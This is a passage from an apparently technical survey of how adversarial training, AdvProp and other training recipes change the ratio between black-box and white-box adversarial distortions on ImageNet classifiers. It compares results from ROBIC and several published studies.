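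The sample is also only 100 images, so chance alone could move each of the two figures by some 15%. The images are probably easy, since all 48 models classify them correctly, but this should raise both distortions and so affect R less than either one. The paper uses CoaT-Lite Small as an illustration and reports only transfer-attack scores for the other 47 models, so it is unclear whether the ratio of 51 is typical of transformers.

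### Other transformers

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) measured both distortions on eight models: two plain vision transformers (ViT), two MLP-Mixers and four ResNets. Like ViTs, MLP-Mixers work on patches, but they relate them through simpler layers. Two of the ResNets were also trained on a huge collection of hashtagged pictures.

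The white-box attacks were DeepFool and CW, and the black-box attack was the Boundary Attack, run on 100 images. The table gives the l2 norms of the perturbations as root mean square grey levels. The white-box column shows the lower of the DeepFool and CW results, and the last column shows R for CW alone.

| Model | White-box distortion | Black-box distortion | R | R with CW only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
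| ViT-L/16 | 0.30 | 4.87 | 16 | 16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.28 | 2.62 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 0.22 | 1.29 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 1.14 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-50, extra data | 0.10 | 1.21 | 12 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-18, extra data | 0.09 | 0.92 | 11 | 4.8 |

ResNet-50 has a ratio of 6 in Benz and colleagues' results and 28 in ROBIC. Benz and colleagues give no query count, but their black-box figure of 1.14 is less than half of ROBIC's 2.77, which suggests they used many more queries. Their white-box figure is nearly twice ROBIC's, so their white-box attacks probably did not find the nearest boundary. On the ResNet-50 trained with extra data, the two attacks' results differ by a factor of 2.5. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack to convergence, its median distortion was only 1.24 times DeepFool's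 on VGG-19 and 1.12 times on Inception-v3.

Comparisons within the study by Benz and colleagues are more informative than the absolute values. ViT-L/16 has the highest ratio in both columns, which fits the high ratio of CoaT-Lite Small. The result for ViT-B/16 is less clear. Its ratio is higher than that of the ordinary ResNets, but it is lower than that of the ResNets with extra data when DeepFool's results are included.

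The choice of black-box attack could also make transformers look more robust than they are. Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024) argue in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* that most decision-based attacks were built for convolutional networks and don't exploit transformers' sensitivity to changes within single patches. Their attack, AdvViT+, alters the low-frequency content of each 16 by 16 patch separately. They compared eight attacks on two convolutional networks and six transformers, using 100 images.

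Sign-OPT's median l2 norm was 2.5 on ResNet-50 and 15.6 on DeiT-S, a small transformer. On DeiT-S, the median was only 3.4 for AdvViT+ and 3.8 for SurFree, the attack in ROBIC. A study that relied on Sign-OPT would therefore have overestimated the black-box distortion of DeiT-S, and its R, by a factor of more than four. With the best of the eight attacks for each model, the medians for the six transformers range from 2.2 to 5.1, compared with 2.5 for ResNet-50. Some transformers seem harder to fool with queries than ResNet-50, but by a factor of about two at most.

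### Models of 2024 to 2026

No one appears to have published both the white-box and black-box distortions for an ordinary ImageNet model released between 2024 and 2026, so whether a ratio near 28 holds for current models is unknown. Recent papers on black-box attacks mostly report only the black-box distortion, often for older networks. For example, Zhou and colleagues tested transformer designs from 2020 and 2021 and ran no white-box attack.

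*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) studies attackers for whom some queries use up more of the budget than others, and reports median black-box distances for two versions of ViT-B. When those queries count twice as much as the rest, the median l2 norm of its best attack on ViT-B/16 falls from 7.6 to 1.0 as the total budget grows. Dividing these figures by Benz and colleagues' white-box result for ViT-B/16 would give ratios from 18 down to about 2, but the two studies used different images and perhaps different weights. Djilani and colleagues tested black-box attacks on recent defences, but they report success rates, which can't be used to calculate a ratio.

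## What does standard adversarial training do to the ratio?

In ROBIC, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a distortion ratio of 3.9, compared with about 28 for an ordinary ResNet-50. The ratio is lower because the white-box distortion is about 26 times the ordinary network's, while the black-box distortion is only 3.6 times as large. Rahmati and colleagues found the same pattern with different attacks. Both studies probably tested the same trained network, so the evidence is stronger for that network than for adversarial training in general.

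### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on the training images. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, train on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within a fixed budget:

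min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a training image, y its true label, δ the change to the image and ε the training budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. The size of δ can be its l2 or l∞ norm, and the choice affects which changes the network learns to withstand.

If the network still gives the right label at the inner maximum, no change within the budget can fool it on that image, however much the attacker knows. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the white-box attacks described earlier. Each round of training goes like this:

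1. Take a batch of training images with their true labels.
2. Start from each image, often with a small random change added.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds ε, project it back into the budget. With an l2 budget, this means shrinking the whole change to length ε. With an l∞ budget, it means limiting the change to each pixel value to ε.
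5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the loss on the altered images, still with their true labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The next round attacks the updated weights, so the network always trains on examples that work against its current state. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, write steps 3 and 4 for an l∞ budget as

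x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) + α · sign(∇J(x(t), y)) ],

where J is the loss, α the step size, and "clip" the projection. For an l2 budget, the gradient divided by its own length takes the place of its signs. In their own white-box tests they use 20 steps of 0.15ε each, enough to travel three times the budget, so the attack has room to change direction along the edge.

Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with K steps therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

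Standard adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the images. Every attacker has to cross that boundary, so this sets a minimum for the black-box distortion. The training doesn't simulate a black-box attacker, and only measurement can show how far above the minimum such an attacker ends up.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered images. MadryLab's code library, *robustness*, includes three adversarially trained ResNet-50s for ImageNet. The ordinary ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.1%. Training with an l∞ budget of 4/255 lowers this to 62.4%, an l2 budget of 3.0 to 57.9%, and an l∞ budget of 8/255 to 47.9%.

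In return, the networks withstand white-box attacks that defeat the ordinary network almost completely. PGD with an l2 norm of 0.5, a distortion of only 0.33, reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to 3% and the l2-trained network's to 54.4%. The students reused the settings from ordinary training and expect that tuning them would add a few points to the accuracies under attack.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy less in newer models, but the loss hasn't disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models in RobustBench with ordinary models of the same architecture. On average, the robust models are 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The largest loss is 20.5 points, and one model is 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

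### ROBIC's adversarially trained ResNet-50

Maho and colleagues included two ordinary ResNet-50s in ROBIC, so there are two possible baselines for the trained one:

| | Accuracy (%) | White-box half-distortion | Black-box half-distortion | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, torchvision | 77.9 | 0.10 | 2.77 | 28 |
| Ordinary, timm | 80.5 | 0.15 | 4.35 | 29 |
| Adversarially trained | 60.8 | 2.56 | 9.88 | 3.9 |
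| Gain over torchvision | | 26 | 3.6 | |
| Gain over timm | | 17 | 2.3 | |

If the adversarially trained network came from MadryLab, the torchvision network is a better baseline than the timm network, because MadryLab's students kept the settings of ordinary training and use PyTorch's own ResNet-50 for comparison. The timm network has the same architecture as torchvision's but is more accurate and more robust to both attacks, presumably because its developers used a better training recipe. Comparing it with the adversarially trained network mixes the effect of that recipe with the effect of the adversarial examples.

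The ratio falls about sevenfold with either baseline. Rounding and chance each shift a half-distortion by only about 5%, which is too little to explain the fall.

R fell only because the white-box half-distortion grew by a much larger factor than the black-box one. Like model A in the earlier invented examples, the trained network is harder to fool with either attack. For R to stay at 28, the black-box half-distortion would have had to reach about 71 grey levels, more than a quarter of the pixel scale. The trained network's boundary allows a black-box half-distortion as low as 2.56, below the 2.77 of torchvision's ordinary network, so adversarial training could have left the black-box figure unchanged. It rose to 9.88 instead.

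Adversarial training narrows the gap between the two distortions when measured as a ratio, but widens it when measured as a difference. The difference is 2.67 grey levels for the torchvision network and 7.32 for the adversarially trained one. Stealing the weights therefore reduces the distortion an attacker needs by more grey levels for the adversarially trained network, but by a smaller share of the total.

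Image selection may inflate both gains somewhat, because the half-distortions cover 61% of the images for the adversarially trained network and 78% for torchvision's, and the smaller set is presumably easier. The selection probably affects R less, because both of a model's distortions come from the same images.

### Which network did ROBIC test?

Maho and colleagues credit ROBIC's adversarially trained network to Madry's group but don't state its norm or training budget. Maho and colleagues' later study of transfer attacks used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the MadryLab library, so ROBIC's network may well be from there too.

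Of the library's three candidates, the one with an l∞ budget of 8/255 has an accuracy of 47.9%, far too low to match ROBIC's 60.8%. The other two have accuracies of 57.9% and 62.4%, on either side of ROBIC's figure. Chance alone can shift an accuracy measured on 1,000 images by 1.5 points or more, so this comparison doesn't settle which of the two is the match.

The accuracies under attack are more informative. MadryLab lists them for the l2-trained network at several l2 norms, and ROBIC's exponential curve gives an accuracy for the same distortions:

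| l2 norm | Distortion | MadryLab's l2-trained network (%) | ROBIC's curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57.9 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 54.4 | 55.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 50.7 | 50.9 |
| 2.0 | 1.31 | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 35.2 | 35.6 |

The two columns agree to within half a point at norms of 1.0 and above. MadryLab's accuracies fall almost in a straight line. If that line continues a little further, accuracy reaches half its starting value at an l2 norm of about 3.8. This norm corresponds to a distortion of 2.5, close to ROBIC's half-distortion of 2.56.

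ROBIC's network is therefore probably the one trained with an l2 budget of 3.0. MadryLab's figures don't rule out the l∞-trained network with a budget of 4/255, because they include no accuracies under l2 attacks for the l∞-trained networks.

The nearly straight line also suggests that ROBIC's exponential formula fits the trained network less well than ordinary ones. An exponential curve flattens as distortion grows, but MadryLab's network loses 7 to 8 points of accuracy per unit of l2 norm throughout the range. Two half-distortions might well leave it with less than a quarter of its original accuracy.

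### The gain under different attacks and query budgets

Rahmati and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps as much against decision-based attackers as it does against white-box ones. They compared an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, which they also credit to Madry's group. They don't state the norm or perturbation budget used to train it.

On 1,000 correctly classified validation images, the white-box attack DeepFool needed a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.209 for the ordinary network and 3.618 for the adversarially trained one, which is 17.3 times as large. It also needed fewer steps on the adversarially trained network, which is relevant to why the gap between white-box and black-box robustness narrowed.

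For the black-box measurements, they used 300 images that both networks classify correctly. Testing both networks on the same images avoids the selection problem in ROBIC. They ran three decision-based attacks (the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA) and recorded the l2 norm each had reached after a given number of queries.

All three black-box attacks needed larger changes to the image on the adversarially trained network at the same query budget, but the increase was generally smaller than DeepFool's. The increase grew as the attacks made more queries. Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps less against attackers who know less about the network. They plot the black-box increases without listing the values, so we can't compute an exact ratio.

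We should expect the growth with queries, because the two distortions get closer as the attacker makes more queries. If the distortions became equal on both networks, the black-box gain would equal the white-box gain, and R would be 1 with or without adversarial training.

The sevenfold fall that ROBIC found with 5,000 queries can't hold at every query budget, because Brendel and colleagues' much longer attack had already brought R down to about 1.15 on an ordinary ResNet-50. That leaves almost no gap for adversarial training to narrow.

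How much R falls also depends on the black-box attack. GeoDA and HopSkipJump found perturbations of almost the same l2 norm on the ordinary network, but GeoDA found much smaller ones on the adversarially trained network. The black-box gain is therefore smaller when measured with GeoDA, and R falls more. Rahmati and colleagues attribute GeoDA's advantage to its explicit assumption that the decision boundary is nearly flat.

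An attacker can choose the best attack for each network, so the fairest measure of the black-box gain is the smallest distortion found on the trained network divided by the smallest found on the ordinary one. ROBIC uses SurFree on both. Given CGBA's lead on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the smallest black-box distortion for ROBIC's trained network at 5,000 queries is probably below 9.88, and that network's ratio is probably below 3.9. A better attack would also lower the ordinary network's ratio, so the sevenfold difference could grow or shrink.

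### Comparing the two studies

Rahmati and colleagues don't state their pixel scale, and without it their norms can't be converted to grey levels. Three scales are in common use, and only one of them gives plausible results:

- On a scale from 0 to 255, the ordinary network's norm of 0.209 would be a distortion of about 0.0005, nearly 200 times smaller than ROBIC's 0.10.
- If the norms apply to inputs rescaled by the standard deviation of ImageNet pixels, the distortions would be about 0.03 and 0.5. DeepFool would then have beaten ROBIC's white-box attack by a factor of three to five, which is hard to believe given how well that attack agrees with PGD and CW.
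- On a scale from 0 to 1, the distortions are 0.14 and 2.38, close to ROBIC's values.

The scale is therefore almost certainly 0 to 1. In grey levels, the studies compare as follows:

| | ROBIC, torchvision baseline | ROBIC, timm baseline | Rahmati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | BP | BP | DeepFool |
| Ordinary network | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Trained network | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.38 |
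| White-box gain | 26 | 17 | 17 |
| Black-box attack | SurFree | SurFree | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, GeoDA |
| Black-box gain | 3.6 | 2.3 | generally below 17, rising with queries |

The white-box distortions of the trained network differ by only 7%, although the two groups used different attacks and images. This makes it unlikely that a failed white-box attack produced the high figure in ROBIC. Gradient masking could still inflate both distortions, since both attacks rely on gradients, but the black-box results show no sign of it on this network. SurFree needs almost four times as much distortion as BP, so it found no closer adversarial examples.

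Rahmati and colleagues' gain of 17 matches the gain for the timm baseline in the table, but this may be a coincidence. If their norms are means, the ordinary network's median would be about 0.095, as calculated earlier. The trained network's median would stay near 2.4, because its accuracy falls in a nearly straight line and its mean and median should therefore be close. The gain in medians would then be about 25, almost the same as ROBIC's 26 for the torchvision baseline.

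Another possible explanation is that DeepFool overshoots more on the ordinary network than on the adversarially trained one, which would also lower the gain. Either way, the white-box gain is several times ROBIC's black-box gain, and the effect has the same direction in both studies. But both studies probably measured the same trained network, so their agreement can't show that other adversarially trained networks behave the same way.

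### Other measurements, budgets and norms

Paired measurements on other adversarially trained ImageNet models do exist, but not in a form that gives a ratio. Dong and colleagues tested eight ImageNet models in 2020, three of which had adversarial examples in their training:

- Ens-AT, an Inception v3 that trained partly on adversarial examples made on other networks
- ALP, a ResNet-50 that learned to give an image and its adversarial version similar scores
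- FD, a ResNet-152 with extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal features

Dong and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds and plotted accuracy against distortion for both white-box and decision-based attacks. Readers could in principle estimate half-distortions for both attackers from these curves, but the paper gives no numbers for them. The only normally trained model was an Inception v3, so only Ens-AT has a baseline with the same architecture. Gains for the other two models would mix the effects of training and architecture.

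In their study of transfer attacks, Maho and colleagues also ran white-box and black-box attacks on MadryLab's adversarially trained ResNet-50, but they didn't publish the two resulting distortions.

How the ratio changes with the training budget is therefore an open question. MadryLab's figures for its two l∞-trained networks cover only white-box robustness. By interpolation, PGD halves the accuracy of the 4/255 network at an l∞ norm of about 4.4/255, and of the 8/255 network at about 6.6/255. Doubling the training budget thus makes the network about 1.5 times as robust by this measure and lowers ordinary accuracy by another 14.5 points. The ratio, measured in l∞ norms, would keep falling only if the black-box figure rose by a factor of less than 1.5.

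At an attack budget of 4/255, the two networks have almost the same accuracy, 33.6% and 33.1%. The stronger training helps mainly at larger distortions. Half-distortion makes the benefit look larger because it's measured relative to each network's starting accuracy, which is much lower for the 8/255 network.

No one has also measured whether l2 or l∞ training narrows the ratio more. An l∞ budget of 4/255 allows changes with an l2 norm of up to about 6.1, twice the l2 training budget of 3.0, but a change reaches that norm only if it is spread evenly over the whole image. A change concentrated on a few pixels can exceed the l∞ budget with a small l2 norm. ROBIC's two attacks minimise the l2 norm and may find such changes, so an l∞-trained network could have a smaller white-box gain in ROBIC than its l∞ results suggest.

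Testing this wouldn't require new training. Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) is a public collection of networks trained for both norms and several budgets, including a Wide ResNet with an l2 budget of only 0.01. Measuring the ratio across such a series would show whether it drops as soon as training includes adversarial examples or only at the large budgets that reduce accuracy the most.

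### The strongest models in 2026

Robust ImageNet models have improved a great deal since the ResNet-50s above. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four high-performing ones with human vision. All four were trained with three PGD steps and an l∞ budget of 4/255, and the attacks use the same budget. The accuracies are for 1,000 validation images.

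| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Under 100-step PGD (%) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 197 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 | 52.2 | 87 |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 45 |

Under 100-step PGD, Swin-L, a transformer, keeps 80% of its ordinary accuracy, while MadryLab's ResNet-50 with the same training budget keeps 53%. Size probably accounts for some of the improvement, since Madry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. The training recipes also differed. ViT-B/16, Swin-L and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) with stronger augmentation (more random alteration of the images), while ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule.

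In July 2026, Bunzel found that a version of Swin-L topped RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, with 78.8% ordinary accuracy and 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The model's developers had added MeanSparse, a step after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The newest models in RobustBench date from 2024, so the ranking could be missing stronger ones.

These models are more robust to white-box attacks than the ResNet-50s. An l∞ change of 4.4/255 roughly halves the accuracy of MadryLab's 4/255 network, whereas Swin-L keeps most of its accuracy at 4/255. The effect on the ratio depends on whether black-box distortion has risen as fast as white-box distortion, and neither Bunzel nor Reznik and colleagues measured black-box distortion. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack, but it runs at the same fixed budget as the white-box ones, so it doesn't give a minimal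 distortion. There is no well-known measurement of the ratio for Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L, and ROBIC's 3.9 may be a poor guide because it comes from a much smaller network that was probably trained with an l2 budget.

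## What do AdvProp and other training recipes do to it?

In ROBIC, AdvProp lowers the distortion ratio of a small network from 21 to 14, because it raises white-box distortion 1.8-fold and black-box distortion only 1.2-fold. Noisy Student, a recipe without adversarial examples, lowers the ratio of the same architecture to 12, mainly by making the network easier to fool with queries. On ResNet-50, a better ordinary recipe raises both distortions by about half and leaves the ratio almost unchanged.

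### How AdvProp works

Standard adversarial training makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) tried to improve that accuracy by using adversarial examples as extra training data to prevent overfitting. Earlier attempts to mix clean and adversarial images had mostly lowered accuracy on ImageNet, and Xie and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause.

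Batch normalisation is a type of layer that keeps a network's internal values in a steady range. For each internal feature x it computes

x̂ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learns. The layer also stores running averages of μ and σ for use after training. Xie and colleagues argue that clean and adversarial images produce different statistics, so a μ and σ computed over a mixture fit neither kind.

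AdvProp therefore gives every normalisation layer a second, auxiliary copy. Each round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack the network with PGD while it uses the auxiliary normalisation, to make an adversarial copy of each image.
3. Run the clean images through the network with the main normalisation and compute their loss.
4. Run the adversarial copies through it with the auxiliary normalisation and compute their loss.
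5. Add the two losses and adjust the weights to lower the sum.

All the other layers are shared, so they learn from both kinds of image. After training, AdvProp discards the auxiliary normalisation and keeps only the main one, so the finished classifier is the same size and speed as an ordinary network.

According to *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022), AdvProp training with a five-step attack takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. The attack accounts for five-sevenths of that computation, and training on the clean and adversarial images accounts for one-seventh each.

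### Accuracy and the strength of the attacker

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp mainly on EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks ranging in size from B0 to B7. AdvProp raised B7's ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gains were larger on difficult images. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other common corruptions to the validation images, B7's mean corruption error fell from 59.4 to 52.9. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

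The separate normalisation matters most for networks with less capacity. On ResNet-50, mixing clean and adversarial images with a single normalisation lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. On B7, mixing with a single normalisation raised accuracy by 0.6 points, almost as much as AdvProp.

Xie and colleagues varied the attacker's l∞ budget from one to four grey levels and its number of steps from one to five. B7 was most accurate when trained with the strongest of these attackers, but B0 was most accurate with the weakest. AdvProp raised B0's accuracy from 77.3% to 77.6% with the one-level attacker but lowered it to 77.1% with the four-level one.

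The best attacker also depends on whether the developer cares more about accuracy or corruption error. When Mei and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AdvProp, accuracy was 77.5% with a one-step attacker and 77.0% with a five-step attacker, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. But the five-step attacker gave a lower corruption error, at 52.0 against 54.3 for the one-step attacker.

None of these results measures robustness to adversarial attacks. A corruption such as blur isn't chosen to fool the network, so a network can classify corrupted images accurately and still have its decision boundary very close to every image.

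### ROBIC's EfficientNets

ROBIC includes three EfficientNets with 5.29 million parameters each, which matches B0. They differ only in how their developers trained them:

| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | White-box half-distortion | Black-box half-distortion | R | White-box gain | Black-box gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.8 | 0.17 | 3.56 | 21 | – | – |
| AdvProp | 84.3 | 0.31 | 4.35 | 14 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
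| Noisy Student | 82.7 | 0.19 | 2.37 | 12 | 1.1 | 0.67 |

Maho and colleagues count a fourth model, EfficientNet EdgeTPU Small, as having the same architecture. It has 5.44 million parameters, so its architecture must be slightly different, and the table leaves it out.

AdvProp makes the network harder to fool with either a white-box or a black-box attack. The increase in white-box distortion alone would have lowered R to 11.5, but black-box distortion also rose, so R is 14. Standard adversarial training shows the same pattern on a much larger scale, with R falling to 3.9.

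The text of the ROBIC paper gives the ratio of AdvProp's black-box to white-box half-distortion as 10, but the values in the table put it between 13.8 and 14.3, allowing for rounding. A ratio of 10 would require a white-box half-distortion of about 0.44 or a black-box one of 3.1. A black-box value of 3.1 would reverse the finding for black-box attackers, because it is below the plain network's 3.56.

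The plain network may not be a perfect baseline. Maho and colleagues don't name the weight files they used, and the timm library offers plain EfficientNet-B0 weights from more than one source. If the two networks' training also differed in schedule or augmentation, part of the gain attributed to AdvProp comes from those differences. The strength of the attack used to train ROBIC's AdvProp network is also unknown.

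Noisy Student gives a similar ratio for a different reason. Its teacher network, trained on ImageNet, labels a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. A student network then learns from ImageNet and these newly labelled pictures, with the images heavily altered and parts of the network randomly switched off during training. The student can become the next teacher, and the cycle repeats.

Noisy Student's ratio falls mostly because its black-box distortion drops by a third. R would be 14 if only the black-box distortion had changed, and 19 if only the white-box distortion had changed. Rounding and chance could account for most of the white-box gain of 1.1, but the black-box drop is too large for that.

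The two recipes therefore have similar ratios, but an attacker with 5,000 queries needs almost twice as much distortion against the AdvProp network as against the Noisy Student one. It is unclear why Noisy Student does so badly here. SurFree may be particularly effective against this network, and running a second black-box attack on all three networks would test that.

### Two ordinary recipes for ResNet-50

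The two ordinary ResNet-50s in ROBIC show that a training recipe can raise both distortions without changing their ratio, R. Timm's network has 1.5 times the white-box half-distortion of torchvision's and 1.6 times the black-box half-distortion, so R only rises from 28 to 29, well within rounding error.

Torchvision's weights come from a plain recipe with random crops and flips. The weights that timm provided in early 2021 were probably ones its developer had trained for 200 epochs with much heavier augmentation. Each batch contained clean images and two altered versions of them, and an extra loss term penalised differences between the predictions for the three versions. Like AdvProp, this recipe used separate batch normalisation for clean and altered images, but the alterations were random changes of colour, shape and position, not adversarial ones. The library has since replaced these weights,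 so its default ResNet-50 today is a different network from the one in ROBIC.

The timm recipe has a slightly smaller white-box gain than AdvProp on EfficientNet-B0 (1.5 against 1.8) and a larger black-box gain (1.6 against 1.2). The architectures and baselines differ, so the recipes can't be ranked on these figures. But ordinary augmentation can evidently come close to AdvProp's white-box gain, and training can raise black-box distortion without adversarial examples.

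### Why does AdvProp add so little white-box robustness?

Standard adversarial training raised ResNet-50's white-box distortion about 26-fold in ROBIC, while AdvProp raised EfficientNet's only 1.8-fold. This could be because AdvProp trains against a weak attacker and discards the normalisation used for the adversarial examples.

AdvProp's attacker is weaker in only some respects. In most of their comparisons, Xie and colleagues used a budget of four grey levels, the 4/255 customary for robust ImageNet models, and five steps, more than the three used to train the strong 2026 models described earlier. They also trained B7 with six grey levels and seven steps, which raised its accuracy slightly further, to 85.3%. But the best setting for B0 was one grey level and a single step. According to *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022), AdvProp's attacker also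 pushes each image towards a randomly chosen wrong label. Most of the 999 wrong labels have little to do with the picture, so this attack is easier to resist than one that accepts any wrong label.

Adversarial training can fail when the attack used in training is very weak. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on clean and adversarial images, with a few parameters reserved for each kind. When they trained with either of two one-step attacks, the network had no robustness, even when it used the parameters reserved for adversarial images. When they trained with a two-step attack, its accuracy under attack was 49.9%, and with five steps it was 50.3%. They suspect that a network trained against a one-step attack learns to resist only that attack.

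The auxiliary normalisation that AdvProp discards seems to matter more, because the trained network is robust mainly when using it. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, wanted robustness, so they trained a ResNet-152 with AdvProp's two normalisations and kept the auxiliary one. With that normalisation, the network was 38.3% accurate under a 2,000-step PGD attack with a budget of 16 grey levels, compared with 39.2% for a network trained only on adversarial images. With the main normalisation, it was 79.3% accurate on clean images, slightly better than the 78.9% of an ordinary ResNet-152.

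Later studies attacked networks in both modes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, found that a ResNet-26 with only its main normalisation had 69.7% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 0% under a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, repeated the comparison with a ResNet-18 on the small images of CIFAR-10. In the table, the clean mode is the one that AdvProp would keep:

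| Network | Attack | Clean mode: ordinary accuracy (%) | Clean mode: under attack (%) | Adversarial mode: ordinary accuracy (%) | Adversarial mode: under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 40-step PGD, 4/255 | 83.6 | 0.01 | 77.7 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (Zhang and colleagues) | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 94.9 | 0.10 | 82.8 | 46.2 |

Both networks were trained against attackers strong enough to make the adversarial mode robust, yet the clean mode has almost no robustness. A stronger attacker would therefore probably not have improved AdvProp's white-box distortion much. This fits the training procedure, in which the attack in step 2 always runs against the network with its auxiliary normalisation. The clean mode, which is the version developers use, is never attacked during training, and its loss is computed on clean images alone.

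These near-zero accuracies are compatible with ROBIC's 1.8-fold gain, because an l∞ budget of 4/255 is too large for a gain of that size to show. The budget allows a distortion of up to 4, about 13 times AdvProp's half-distortion. If accuracy halves with every further half-distortion, as in ROBIC's formula, only about 0.01% would be left at a distortion of 4. The plain EfficientNet's accuracy would be even closer to zero, so both models would appear to fail completely.

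AdvProp's small gain may come from the shared layers. Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalisation on clean ones. Its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, so features learned from adversarial images are useful for clean images too. When they instead retrained the normalisation of a clean-trained network on adversarial images, its accuracy under attack stayed at 0%. AdvProp's shared layers, unlike that network's, also learn from adversarial images. This could move the decision boundary a little further from the images even in the clean mode, though no one has tested this directly.

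### Which part of the normalisation carries the robustness?

Xie and Yuille view clean and adversarial images as coming from two different distributions, so they attribute the effect to the statistics μ and σ. Later experiments suggest that the learned scale γ and offset β are responsible instead.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with shared normalisation statistics but a separate scale and offset for clean and adversarial images. In its adversarial mode, it was as robust as a network that also kept separate statistics. They also tried layer normalisation and group normalisation, which compute statistics within each image and so can't mix the two kinds. With a shared scale and offset, these networks lost their robustness too.

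Xie and Yuille had earlier found that group normalisation works well without any separation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute their different result to their stronger attack, which counted any wrong label as a success. Xie and Yuille's attack targeted random labels and missed failures that the stronger one exposed.

The two modes can share almost all of their parameters. In the ViT-B/16 above, which has 86 million parameters, the only difference was that each mode had its own classification token, a list of 768 learned numbers that the network processes along with the image patches. Blending the two tokens in different proportions produces networks that range smoothly from accurate to robust.

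Zhang and colleagues tested the two components separately on CIFAR-10. With shared statistics and a separate scale and offset, robustness was 44.6% in the adversarial mode, close to the 46.2% with everything separate, but only 0.04% in the clean mode. With separate statistics and a shared scale and offset, robustness was 43.0% in both modes, and the clean mode was 89.2% accurate on ordinary images. At twice the budget, however, the clean mode's robustness in this second design also fell to 0%.

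On this evidence, AdvProp's clean mode is fragile because its scale and offset are trained only on clean images. Developers who wanted to keep some robustness could try sharing those parameters between clean and adversarial images, though this would lower accuracy somewhat. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that sharing would work only for small perturbation budgets. It might not work on ImageNet, where Rebuffi and colleagues found that a ViT-B/16 with no separate parameters had 0% accuracy under attack after mixed training.

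### Label smoothing, mixup and more recent tests

Modern training recipes often include label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct label slightly less than full probability. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. Neither has a well-established effect on the two distortions.

Lower confidence alone doesn't move a network's decision boundary. Halving all of the network's scores, for example, makes it less confident but leaves every image's label the same. Label smoothing can therefore change the true distances to the boundary only if it leads training to a different boundary. It could also raise the measured white-box distortion through gradient masking.

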